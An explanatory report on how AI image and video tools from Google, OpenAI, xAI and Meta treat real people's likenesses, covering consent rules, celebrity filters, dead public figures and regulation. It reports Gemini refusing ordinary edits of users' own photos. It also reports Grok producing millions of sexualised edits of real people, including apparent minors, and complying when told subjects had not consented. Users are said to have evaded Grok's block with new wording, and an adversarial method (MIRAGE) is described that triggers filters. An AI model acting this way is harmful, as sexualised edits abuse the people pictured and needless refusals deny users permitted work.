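This kind of rule harms satire, as does DALL·E 3's ban on public figures. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) proposes removing the celebrity's likeness and keeping the rest of the picture. A tool could do this instead of refusing, but it would still ruin a joke about a particular person.

Protection for private individuals depends almost entirely on rules about content. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of requests for fake nudes on the anonymous message board 4chan, found that 12,615 requests, or about 75% of the total, targeted people who were not celebrities, whom a celebrity filter would miss. Other users fulfilled about 22% of those requests, compared with 25% of the requests for celebrities. Roughly 2,700 requests for ordinary people were therefore fulfilled, more than twice the number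 for celebrities. The study covers one board rather than Gemini's users, but a ban on sexualised edits has to apply to unknown faces to protect most of these targets.

People may eventually be able to make their photographs harder to edit. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a way to add nearly invisible changes to a picture so that an editor's safety filter misclassifies it as forbidden material and refuses it. In the main test, this protected 88.5% of photos from Gemini, 94% from Grok and all of them from OpenAI's image model. The best earlier method protected no more than 14.2% from any of the three. But people would have to treat each photo before posting it, so the method doesn't protect pictures already online or on someone else's phone. It also relies on a filter error, so a developer that reduced over-refusal could remove the protection by accident.

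### What Google's own rules cover

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* contain no rule about public figures. They cover child safety, dangerous activities, gore, harmful inaccuracies, harassment and sexually explicit material, regardless of who is in the picture. The rule on inaccuracies concerns threats to health, safety or finances. A fake image of a neighbour being arrested might count as bullying, but it is harder to say which guideline the same image of a senator would break.

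The instructions for editing uploads are no more specific. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* tells users not to violate other people's privacy rights and limits editing to adults. It doesn't distinguish a celebrity's photo from a friend's, and it suggests making memes, which often feature famous people. The safety policies in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) also list only types of harmful content, even though this model refused all ten public figures. The card for Nano Banana 2 has the same list.

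Google gives developers a setting that controls whether a model may generate "prominent people", and the stated default is to allow it. This seems to contradict the refusals that Zhang and colleagues recorded. One possible explanation is that, according to Google's documentation, the model can decline a request itself or a separate filter can block it, so a developer could switch off the filter and still get a refusal from the model. The setting might also have been added after the test.

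Some outside guides describe a firmer ban. APIYI, a vendor whose documentation helps developers use Google's models, states that Google has rejected edits of celebrities and politicians since Nano Banana 2 launched in February 2026. The model card doesn't mention this change. Zhang and colleagues found refusals in Nano Banana Pro, but Google released that model in November 2025, so their result can't confirm that the rules tightened in February. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, reached Google's image editor, Google Pics, in November 2026. That model may treat famous faces differently.

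Neither type of rule clearly covers the Gemini edit that put a gun in Alex Pretti's hand. Pretti was a private individual until the shooting, so a filter for famous faces would not have applied to the edit. An image of a man holding a gun is also not gory, sexual or obviously harassing. The harm came from a false detail in a news picture, and Google's guidelines for Gemini have no general rule against adding one.

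### Refusals of ordinary photographs

Gemini has also blocked harmless edits of people who are not famous. One paying subscriber complained that it would not correct the colours or change the background in a personal photograph, even though the face was partly hidden. Gemini gave no reason. The subscriber later wrote in the same thread, *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, that the problem had disappeared within 48 hours. OpenAI's age classifier could also prevent adults from editing their own photos, but OpenAI published the classifier's error rate, so outsiders could estimate how often that would happen.

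A developer used Nano Banana Pro to show customers how clothes would look on them. According to a post in *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, the tool worked with pictures based on customers' own photos when the clothes were for the office or hiking, but often refused sleepwear and beachwear. A stricter filter for sexualised images protects people from strangers who might misuse their photos, but it can also stop them from using their own photos to try on swimsuits.

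A filter for famous faces can also affect unknown people. A reply in *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, on Google's developer forum, suggests that Gemini may block an image if the face in the reference photo closely resembles a celebrity's. Another reply, in *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, says that training data full of film stars can make even an invented face look like an actor's. If these explanations are right, Gemini already has the same problem with lookalikes that OpenAI would have if it matched uploads against its opt-out list.

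Text-only requests have run into similar problems. In July 2026, a subscriber reported in *Nano Banana Pro in Flow* that Google's tool would make a portrait of a smiling woman but not of a smiling woman holding a notebook. According to *Critical Usability Failure*, another user asked for a symbolic picture of a king's shadow losing its crown, and Gemini refused on the grounds that the request involved a public figure, although it included no real king.

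These complaints show that over-refusals happen but not how often, because people rarely post on a forum when an edit works. Google's model cards mention efforts to reduce false positives in its safety evaluations but give no rate for wrongly refused edits.

### Relatives and friends in Google Photos

In April 2026, Google began letting paying subscribers in the United States generate pictures based on their Google Photos libraries, without uploading anything to the chat. The feature is part of Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's other Google services. It became free for eligible US users in June (Constantin, 2026, *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users*).

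Google Photos lets users label the faces in their albums, and Gemini can use those labels to find family members and friends. In an example from Chip.pl's *Twoje wspomnienia w nowej odsłonie* (2026), a user asks for a clay-animation picture of the family enjoying a favourite activity. Gemini identifies the family members, finds photographs of them and chooses something they often do, such as cycling. If it picks the wrong photo, the user can correct it, and a button shows which photos it used.

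The labels let a user call up a private person's face with a word, much as a famous name can call up a senator's. Gemini has probably never learned what the user's sister looks like, but a label connects her to dozens of photographs. A filter would need labelled photographs like these to recognise private individuals, but here they help the user depict them.

According to heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2*, the account holder must first let Google access the photo collection through Personal Intelligence. Google promises not to train its models on the private photos, although it may use limited information such as prompts and responses. The sister has no part in these steps, and she may not know that her brother has labelled her face or connected the album to an image generator. PhotoWorkout's *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included* raises the same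 objection on behalf of children, who never personally agreed.

Most families would probably not mind a clay-animation picture, and people have long put relatives on birthday cards without written consent. A relative can also complain to the account holder, which is easier than tracing a stranger online. But complaining is little help if the account holder is a former partner who kept the album after a bitter separation. The content rules still forbid sexual or harassing pictures, but they don't give the person pictured a way to refuse other kinds.

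Google lets users generate personalised images from the age of 13 but reserves editing for adults. Both limits depend on the user's age, but a child in the album may be much younger.

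## Sora's consent rules for the living and requests on behalf of the dead

Google lets an account holder turn labelled photographs of a sister into new pictures without asking her, but OpenAI's video app Sora required her permission. Although Sora made videos, it is relevant to photo-editing rules because OpenAI gave Sora and ChatGPT opposite defaults. From March 2025, ChatGPT could depict any adult public figure who had not opted out. Sora 2, released that September, was supposed to depict a living person only if that person had opted in. OpenAI explained in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that it had made Sora's policies stricter than those for images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound.

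### The first Sora and photos of people

OpenAI released the first Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024. The model could turn a still photo into a video, but only a small group of early testers could upload photos of people, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024). Artists had told the company that they valued the feature, but outside testers had found that OpenAI needed stronger filters to stop people from turning innocent uploads into erotic, violent or deceptive videos. In a letter to two US senators that month, Park (2024) wrote that OpenAI had testers dedicated to trying to make sexual deepfakes.

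The restriction depended on who was using the tool, regardless of who was in the photo. Most users could not animate a picture of anyone, whether a senator, a neighbour or themselves. For requests without a photo, OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes software that rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures. OpenAI expected the rewriting to also make private individuals' names less likely to produce their likenesses.

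Even the testers could not upload photos of children. The classifier used to enforce this rule missed 34 of 1,589 realistic images of children and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 (2.6%) realistic images of adults. The version that OpenAI later adapted for ChatGPT wrongly flagged a far larger share of adults, though on a different set of images.

### How a living person gave permission in Sora 2

Sora 2 came with a social app that was invitation-only at first. Users who wanted to appear in videos made a short recording in the app, filming themselves from several angles and speaking aloud. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes the recording as a way to verify their identity and capture their likeness. OpenAI called the result a cameo and later renamed it a character.

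The owner of a cameo then chose who could use it: only the owner, people the owner approved, mutual followers or everyone. According to OpenAI's *Characters*, owners could also add written instructions, such as never to appear in violent or political videos, or always to wear a felt hat. Owners could see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete any of these videos and withdraw permission at any time.

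Users were not supposed to be able to get round this rule by uploading a photo. OpenAI restricted uploads of images showing photorealistic people and banned video uploads, according to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). CNBC (2025) reported on launch day that users could not generate a person from a written prompt or an image unless that person had submitted a verified cameo. A user therefore could not put a neighbour in a video by uploading a snapshot, and this protection applied even if the neighbour had never heard of Sora.

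The recording addresses a weakness of photo-editing tools, which cannot determine from an upload whether the person in it consented. Supplying somebody else's face and voice in a live recording is much harder than ticking a box on their behalf. But OpenAI published no figure for how often Sora depicted people who had not made a recording. Its tests measured content filters, which, for example, blocked 98.4% of the forbidden sexual material that used somebody's likeness and allowed 97.6% of the acceptable material in the same category.

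Permission to appear in a video also doesn't settle what the video may show. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, demanded in November 2025 that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. Fortune (2025) reported that the group's policy advocate J.B. Branch argued that women were being harassed with fetish videos that got past the ban on nudity. A woman who had opened her cameo to everyone could delete such a video from Sora, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

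### Historical figures and the King estate

In the system card, OpenAI committed to blocking videos of real people, except users who had consented. Read literally, that covers the dead, who cannot record a cameo. But NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* reports that users could make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. When reporters asked about this in early October, OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures and said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to stop. It did not define "recently deceased", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

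In tests by TechCrunch, Sora would not generate Jimmy Carter, who died in 2024, or Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, but it did generate Robin Williams, who died in 2014, and Richard Nixon. The date of death therefore does not explain which figures it refused. Jackson had appeared in some of the earliest Sora videos, so OpenAI probably blocked him after the launch. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* treats that block as an early effect of the new policy.

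Martin Luther King Jr. became the main test of the policy. Users made realistic videos of King stealing from a grocery shop and speeding away from the police. PC Gamer describes another in which he made monkey noises while delivering the "I Have a Dream" speech. On October 7, his daughter Bernice King joined Williams's daughter Zelda in publicly asking people to stop. On October 16, OpenAI and the King estate announced that the company had paused all depictions of King at the estate's request while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures.

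In the announcement, OpenAI also extended its earlier offer beyond the recently dead and invited representatives and estate owners of other historical figures to request the same treatment. In *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would tell a public figure from a historical one, or whether it would decide each request separately. Sora now let an heir or agent opt a dead person out, much as ChatGPT let living public figures opt out.

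Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that waiting for a complaint fitted OpenAI's habit of "asking forgiveness, not permission". Publicity and defamation laws vary between states and may not cover deepfakes, so García saw little legal risk in waiting. Her explanation is plausible, but a company that sincerely wanted to leave room for history and satire might have begun the same way.

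### Bryan Cranston and the dispute over "opt-in"

The safeguards for living people had also failed. Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, had not agreed to appear in Sora, but users soon shared videos of him, mostly as the drug maker Walter White. Gizmodo's *Bryan Cranston Was Bothered by Sora 2, But Now He’s Praising OpenAI* describes one in which he and Michael Jackson chat to the camera in a car park, and another that puts the show's main cast in what looks like the Vietnam War. Cranston took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union.

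Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints a joint statement issued on October 20 by Cranston, the union, OpenAI and three bodies representing talent agents. OpenAI expressed regret for the videos and said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in, but did not explain what it had changed in the software. It also promised to respond quickly to complaints. All the parties endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against unauthorised digital replicas.

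Some news outlets presented the opt-in itself as a concession. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* reported that OpenAI at first let celebrities opt out, then switched to an opt-in after a backlash. NPR gave a similar account. Both seem to rely on *Sora update #1*, a blog post that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published on October 3. But in that post Altman announced a change for copyright holders, who would get more control over the use of their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". The comparison makes sense only if the opt-in for likeness already existed.

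OpenAI's launch documents confirm that its rule for living people was opt-in throughout. The system card of September 30 requires "explicit opt-in consent" for the use of a likeness, three weeks before the joint statement described this as the policy "from the start". TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* also refers to a policy that already existed. OpenAI failed to enforce it in Cranston's case. For the dead, OpenAI allowed the use of a likeness by default until somebody objected.

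The confusion is understandable. Two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had publicly opted their clients out of Sora, which should have been unnecessary under an opt-in. It was also unclear which rule covered Cranston's videos, because the face was his but Walter White is a fictional character. At launch, Sora allowed characters from popular franchises unless the owner had blocked them. A request for Walter White could therefore have seemed acceptable and still produced Cranston's face, although OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened.

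A private individual was less exposed to this failure. Users could not produce the neighbour's face by naming a famous role, and the restriction on uploads kept them from supplying it. If a video of the neighbour had still been made, the neighbour could have reported it in the app, but would have had no union or agency to negotiate with OpenAI.

### Whether families should decide for the dead

A strict opt-in rule would prevent Sora from depicting anyone who died before it existed, including Napoleon. The dead therefore need a different rule, and the main options are to let anyone depict them or to let someone decide on their behalf.

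Bernice King, a lawyer and minister, rejected the free speech argument for many of the videos of her father. She wrote that they "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness". She also pointed out that he had never held elected office. The second argument is stronger, because foolish speech can still deserve protection, whereas there is a good reason to keep former officeholders open to criticism. For example, TechCrunch's reporter made a video of Nixon calling for the abolition of the police, as a joke about the former president's politics. Nixon's heirs could suppress it if they had a veto.

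Families understandably want to stop abuse. Strangers were sending Zelda Williams videos of her dead father, for example. But the worst of the King videos were racist, and a content rule could have blocked those without removing King entirely. The pause also ruled out a respectful reconstruction of a speech that nobody had filmed. Biographers do not need a family's permission to write about the dead, and heirs who control how a relative is portrayed may prefer a flattering version.

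False footage could also enter the historical record, since the dead cannot deny having said something. A family's approval does little to prevent this, because an authorised fake of King is no more accurate than an unauthorised one. Visible watermarks address this better, as do provenance marks, which are metadata or hidden signals that identify an image or video as AI-generated. Sora's videos carried both at launch.

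The veto also requires someone to use it. PC Gamer quotes the objection that many dead people have no well-known or well-funded estate. The neighbour's late father was fairly safe, because Sora could not have generated his face from his name. Those most at risk were people whose faces the model had learned but whose families had no lawyers, such as a minor musician or the victim of a widely reported crime.

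### What an opt-in does to commentary on living people

An opt-in rule protects the neighbour as much as Cranston, without either having to do anything. In that respect, Sora came closer than ChatGPT to the equal treatment Joanne Jang had wanted for OpenAI's image tools.

The consent rules restrict people who want to criticise the powerful. Sora would let a user mock Nixon, who left office in 1974, but not a sitting president who hadn't consented. A voter who wanted a video of a senator in handcuffs would have needed the senator to record a cameo and make it available. Even then, the senator could have ruled out political content, viewed the voter's drafts and deleted the result.

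The living public figures whom users could mock were therefore mostly volunteers. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul let users put him in videos, which showed police confronting him over an invented hit-and-run and Paul causing a scene on an aeroplane. He seemed to enjoy it, and reportedly shared a fake video of himself having a meltdown in a Starbucks. According to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami law review article, Altman later announced plans to make money from cameos. Such videos can be funny, but they work more like publicity than criticism when the subject can block them.

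OpenAI could fairly answer that realistic video with a cloned voice is more likely to deceive than a still image, and that the same voter could ask ChatGPT for a cartoon. This is a reasonable defence of a ban in one tool, but it would be much weaker if every developer adopted the same ban for photographs, because voters would then need the senator's permission whichever tool they used.

### The photo rule of March 2026 and the end of Sora

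On March 23, 2026, OpenAI relaxed its rule on uploads, allowing users to make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). It applied stricter content filters to these videos than to cameo videos, and stricter ones still if the photo showed a child or a young-looking adult. It continued to block public figures who had not set up a cameo.

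The new rule protected the neighbour less than the original, which had required the neighbour to make a recording. Now a stranger could simply claim to have permission. OpenAI had also relied on users' word when it let them upload faces to DALL·E 2 in 2022. The stricter filters would have limited the damage from a false claim, but they could not establish whether the neighbour had agreed. The new rule also worked badly for photos of the dead. A user who wanted to animate a photo of a late grandfather, one of the more obvious uses of the feature, could not truthfully attest to his consent, and OpenAI mentioned no exception.

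The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power elsewhere. None of the reasons OpenAI gave involved likeness. The app closed on April 26, about five weeks after the new upload rule. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI said outside developers' access would end on September 24 and promised to delete all data associated with people's use of Sora, which should include the recordings of their faces and voices.

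Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI would try different approaches in Sora and then apply what it learned consistently across its products. The system cards for ChatGPT's 2026 image models focus instead on filtering content.

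## Grok's sexualised edits and the rule that covered every real person

At the end of 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave users of X, its social network, a photo editor that readily put real people in bikinis and underwear. Sora still required a living person's permission at the time. Within two weeks of the editor's release, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted well over a million sexualised images. X then banned one kind of edit for every real person, famous or not.

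### From the new feature to the block

Users were asking Grok to undress people before X introduced a one-click feature for altering photos on the platform. In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website, and requests to undress people on X grew throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. X launched the one-click feature on December 29, as The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

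Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's (2026) New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

A user could reply to someone's photo on X with a short instruction, and Grok's account would publicly post the edited picture. Fedorczyk (2026), an ethicist at Oxford, stressed this immediate publication as well as the editing itself. With most tools, a user has to save a picture and decide to share it, but on X the altered photo could appear directly under the original. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for an image. About 95% were replies, nearly always to someone else's post.

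At first, Musk put the responsibility on users. On January 3 he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Like OpenAI's consent rule for uploads, this threatens users who misbehave but does nothing to prevent the edit.

On January 9, X restricted making images through Grok's public account to paying subscribers (the New York Times gives the date as January 8). X argued that this would make abusers easier to hold accountable. A spokesperson for the British prime minister replied that X had only turned the creation of unlawful images into a "premium service". Subscribers' payment details might help the police after an image was made, but the restriction gave no added protection to a neighbour whose photo a subscriber edited.

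X announced the actual block on January 14.

### What X blocked everywhere, and what it blocked only in some countries

The announcement combined several restrictions. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* quotes the wording, from which their scope can be worked out:

| Restriction | Where it applied | Which version of Grok |
|---|---|---|
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers | Every country | The public account on X |
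| Only paying subscribers may generate or edit images | Every country | The public account on X |
| No generating of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Only countries where such images are illegal | The public account and the Grok tab inside X |

X did not name the countries in the last row. According to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, X's British managing director described a wider location block that would also cover the separate Grok app. In Britain, this depended on a law that was still being planned.

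The worldwide ban therefore covered only one of several ways to reach the image generator. On January 15, Gizmodo's reporter used a free account to open the generator through the Grok tab on X, and Grok's website accepted a request for an image of Musk in a bikini. Location blocks also normally depend on where the user is, so a British ban would not protect a British woman from someone editing her photo in a country without one.

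Within its narrow scope, though, the ban treated people equally. It applied to "real people", with no separate category for politicians, celebrities or private individuals. X could enforce it without recognising faces, which Google's celebrity filter requires, or keeping a list of people who had objected, as OpenAI does. X only had to determine whether the photo showed a real person and whether the edit would leave that person in revealing clothing, which is fairly easy to tell from the finished image.

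### How three million images were counted

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok's account posted between December 29 and January 8. With the help of AI software, it judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. It then applied those shares to the total, as a table reproduced by The Decoder shows:

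12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.975%, which gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%, which gives an estimated 23,338 that appeared to show children

Both results imply an unrounded total of about 4.62 million, so each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Because the sample is so large, the first estimate has a margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children depends on only 101 pictures, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images over the 11 days.

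Those margins don't account for mislabelled images or for how CCDH defined "sexualised". It counted any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach picture could count. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not consider the prompts. Without the prompts and the original photos, CCDH could not distinguish an edit that undressed someone from a picture of a person who was already in a swimsuit, or who did not exist.

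CCDH also did not establish how many people had consented. Some users asked for edits of their own photos, and Indicator, a publication about online deception, observed that adult content creators were responsible for a sizable part of the visible feed. So three million is an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims. CCDH did not count images of public figures and private individuals separately.

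The New York Times arrived at a lower total by a different method. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, and called this estimate conservative. The two studies' figures for women are closer than their totals. CCDH's three million included men and children, and its estimate for women was just under two million, according to The Independent.

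Bouchaud's earlier sample showed a similar pattern. Of 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. An AI model classified these images too, but a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Most of the sample predates Musk's bikini picture, so the practice was already common when he drew attention to it.

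### Famous and unknown victims

CCDH found sexualised images of Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. It also found one based on a schoolgirl's selfie, and Engadget reported that the edited image was still on X on January 15. Harris and Busch are easy to identify and were named in news reports around the world, while the girl appeared in the press only as an anonymous example from a study. If she or her parents wanted the picture removed, they had to find it and report it themselves.

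Harris and Busch could easily reach the press, but a denial does little against a sexualised edit. Nekima Levy Armstrong could answer the White House's altered photo with a video because the lie was about whether she had cried. Many people who saw a picture of Busch in a bikini knew it was fake, but it still humiliated her.

Most victims were probably not famous. Google's Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images Bouchaud collected, or about 1,200, and these showed more than 350 people. Bouchaud concluded that the overwhelming majority of the rest probably showed regular users of X or minor influencers. The 6% figure covers all the images, not just the sexualised ones, and the people who appeared most often were Donald Trump, Musk and several footballers. Gemini may also have missed lesser-known politicians. Still, a filter that recognised the same faces as Gemini would have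 let through about 94% of the images. The 4chan study found a similar pattern. An opt-out list would also have been little use to the schoolgirl, because the feature was only days old.

Other victims were neither clearly public figures nor clearly private individuals. Indicator reported that Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, said X stopped her from earning money on the platform after she complained about Grok's pictures of her. A court might well treat her as a public figure in some disputes and not in others, but a rule on sexualised edits that covers every real person applies to her either way.

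### Why satire and newsworthiness carry little weight

A ban on edits that put a senator in handcuffs seriously restricts political expression, because the handcuffs express an opinion about the senator's conduct. Undressing the senator usually expresses no such opinion. The handcuffs would lose their political meaning if the edit showed a stranger, but an undressed picture works in much the same way whoever is in it. Grok's users seem to have applied the same few instructions to actresses, politicians and people they had come across on X.

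Newsworthiness is no stronger a defence. An invented picture of a politician's body reveals nothing, whereas an authentic photo of them in an embarrassing situation can reveal something about their behaviour. A genuine paparazzi photograph that someone then alters is a harder case for likeness law. The news in Busch's case was that a widely available tool had made a fake picture of a deputy prime minister's body, and journalists could report that without showing the picture.

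Under the reasoning in *Gertz*, politicians accept a risk of attack, but it is hard to see why this should include sexual humiliation. The risk of such humiliation is also not shared equally. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the female members, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the male members.

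"Linked" is a broad term here, since many results were leftover search entries or pages that put a nudification tool beside a politician's biography. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for only eight members, all of them women. Those affected came from every major political group, which suggests the pictures were not mainly a response to what the politicians had said or voted for. A free-speech exception allowing such images of politicians would in practice make sexual abuse part of the job for women in politics.

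Caricaturists have mocked rulers' bodies for centuries, and some of that work was both crude and politically important. A defender of satire can raise this history as an objection, and it is a good reason for courts to be cautious about punishing an artist. But artists can still draw such images if a company declines to produce photorealistic versions in seconds for anyone who asks.

### A politician in a swimsuit

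A single rule for everyone is hardest to justify when an edit is barely sexual and the joke depends on the revealing clothing. Suppose a senator flies to a beach resort while their home state is flooded. A voter uploads the senator's official portrait and asks for swimming trunks, a deckchair and a cocktail. The picture comments on how the senator did the job, and the joke would make no sense if it showed a stranger. X's ban on revealing clothing could easily block the edit.

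Two examples that came up during the scandal would have had a political point. A bikini picture of Musk could mock the tool's owner with the tool itself, and Musk had already posted one. Fortune reported that Wlodzimierz Czarzasty, the speaker of Poland's parliament, said he would "almost want" Grok to undress him too, to win support for legislation against the practice.

One response is to make an exception for politicians, but the tool would then have to recognise them, and it would fail to recognise a local councillor. It would also have to distinguish mocking a senator's holiday from trying to degrade a female senator, even though the two requests might use identical words. A user's stated purpose is poor evidence of how the picture will affect the person in it. Reuters reporters, for example, asked Grok for a bikini picture of a shy male colleague to share around the office "as a joke".

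A policy could instead allow ordinary swimwear for everyone and ban only underwear, nudity and sexual poses. This would allow the resort joke, but it would also allow what users repeatedly asked Grok to do, which was to put a bikini on a woman who had posted a photo of herself fully dressed.

A cartoon seems to be the best compromise. A tool could refuse the photorealistic edit and offer an obvious drawing of the senator in trunks, or a realistic picture of the senator in a suit on the deckchair. Either would preserve most of the criticism, though photographic realism can make a joke funnier, and a drawing can also be cruel. But an exception would expose thousands of people to photorealistic edits like this, which is worse than a voter losing one version of a joke, so the senator and the neighbour should have the same protection.

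Consent is a better ground for an exception than fame. Czarzasty and Musk could agree to edits of their own pictures, as could someone trying on swimwear in an online shop. A live recording like Sora's could help establish their consent. X's announcement included no such option.

The wording of a rule also affects which edits it catches. After the January block, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which can be a serious violation but which no list of revealing garments would cover. A developer could instead forbid edits that expose more of a person's body than the original photo did. That rule would cover the leotards and the hijab removal, but it would also block a harmless request to take off a coat, so the developer would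 have to accept some unnecessary refusals or judge each edit in context.

### Whether the block held

The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the turn of the year to under 10% by January 13 and 14, according to AI Forensics. The fall began before X announced its ban, so the subscription requirement or earlier, unannounced changes must have contributed.

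Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the Grok chatbot itself by uploading clothed photos of themselves and one another and telling it that the people pictured had not consented. *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the Reuters story carried by the Irish Examiner, reports that in mid-January Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In late January it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%), a drop small enough to be due to chance.

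The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which all refused every time. The people in the photos were not celebrities, so the refusals show that xAI's competitors already had content rules that protected unknown people, at least from requests this blunt.

In April 2026, an NBC News review found dozens of sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok and posted publicly on X in the previous month, NewsX reported. Users had got past the restrictions with new wording and sequences of steps. Dozens in a month is a tiny fraction of the January total, although the review didn't include images that people made in private.

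### What regulators did

French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, 2026. On January 12, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14, and the European Commission did the same on January 26. In February, Britain's privacy regulator opened a case over the use of personal data, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026).

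The division between X and Grok that had left gaps in the block also caused trouble for regulators. Ofcom (2026) said in an October update that it could not investigate images created in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. But it had persuaded the company, now called SpaceXAI, to stop people generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing there. Ofcom dates this restriction to around the start of its investigation in January. The Reuters tests at the end of that month suggest it came later, did not work reliably or did not apply to all the reporters. By October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence on X but had not decided whether the company broke the law.

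Legal definitions of a sexual image may also leave out some sexualised edits. Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify for removal under the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images. The pictures in Reuters' test may have fallen outside that law too, because Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts and Grok did not produce any. It can therefore be useful for a developer's rule to be stricter than the law.

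On December 2, 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* describes it as protecting any identifiable real person, with no lower standard for politicians. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Unlike X's block, the ban depends on consent, so it does not rule out Czarzasty's protest. How far it covers bikini edits may depend on guidelines that the Commission has published only in draft.

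The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Commission's investigation of X was also still open. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing law. That law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X has filed three assessments, none of which covered Grok.

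## Meta's Muse Image and the use of public Instagram accounts

On July 7, 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released an image generator called Muse Image in its chatbot, Meta AI. Grok's users altered a particular photo, usually one that someone had just posted, but Meta AI's users could depict someone without choosing a photo. They could type the name of a public Instagram account, and Meta AI would make new pictures based on that account's photos. Meta withdrew this feature three days later.

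### From a username to a picture

Meta has since cut the passage about the feature from its announcement, but Marketing Edge reprinted the original, which suggested making event invitations and other graphics. Instagram suggested birthday cards and memes about group trips, according to Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*. Ticong (2026) explained in *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* that a request could also combine several references, such as a person from one account with a particular outfit or setting.

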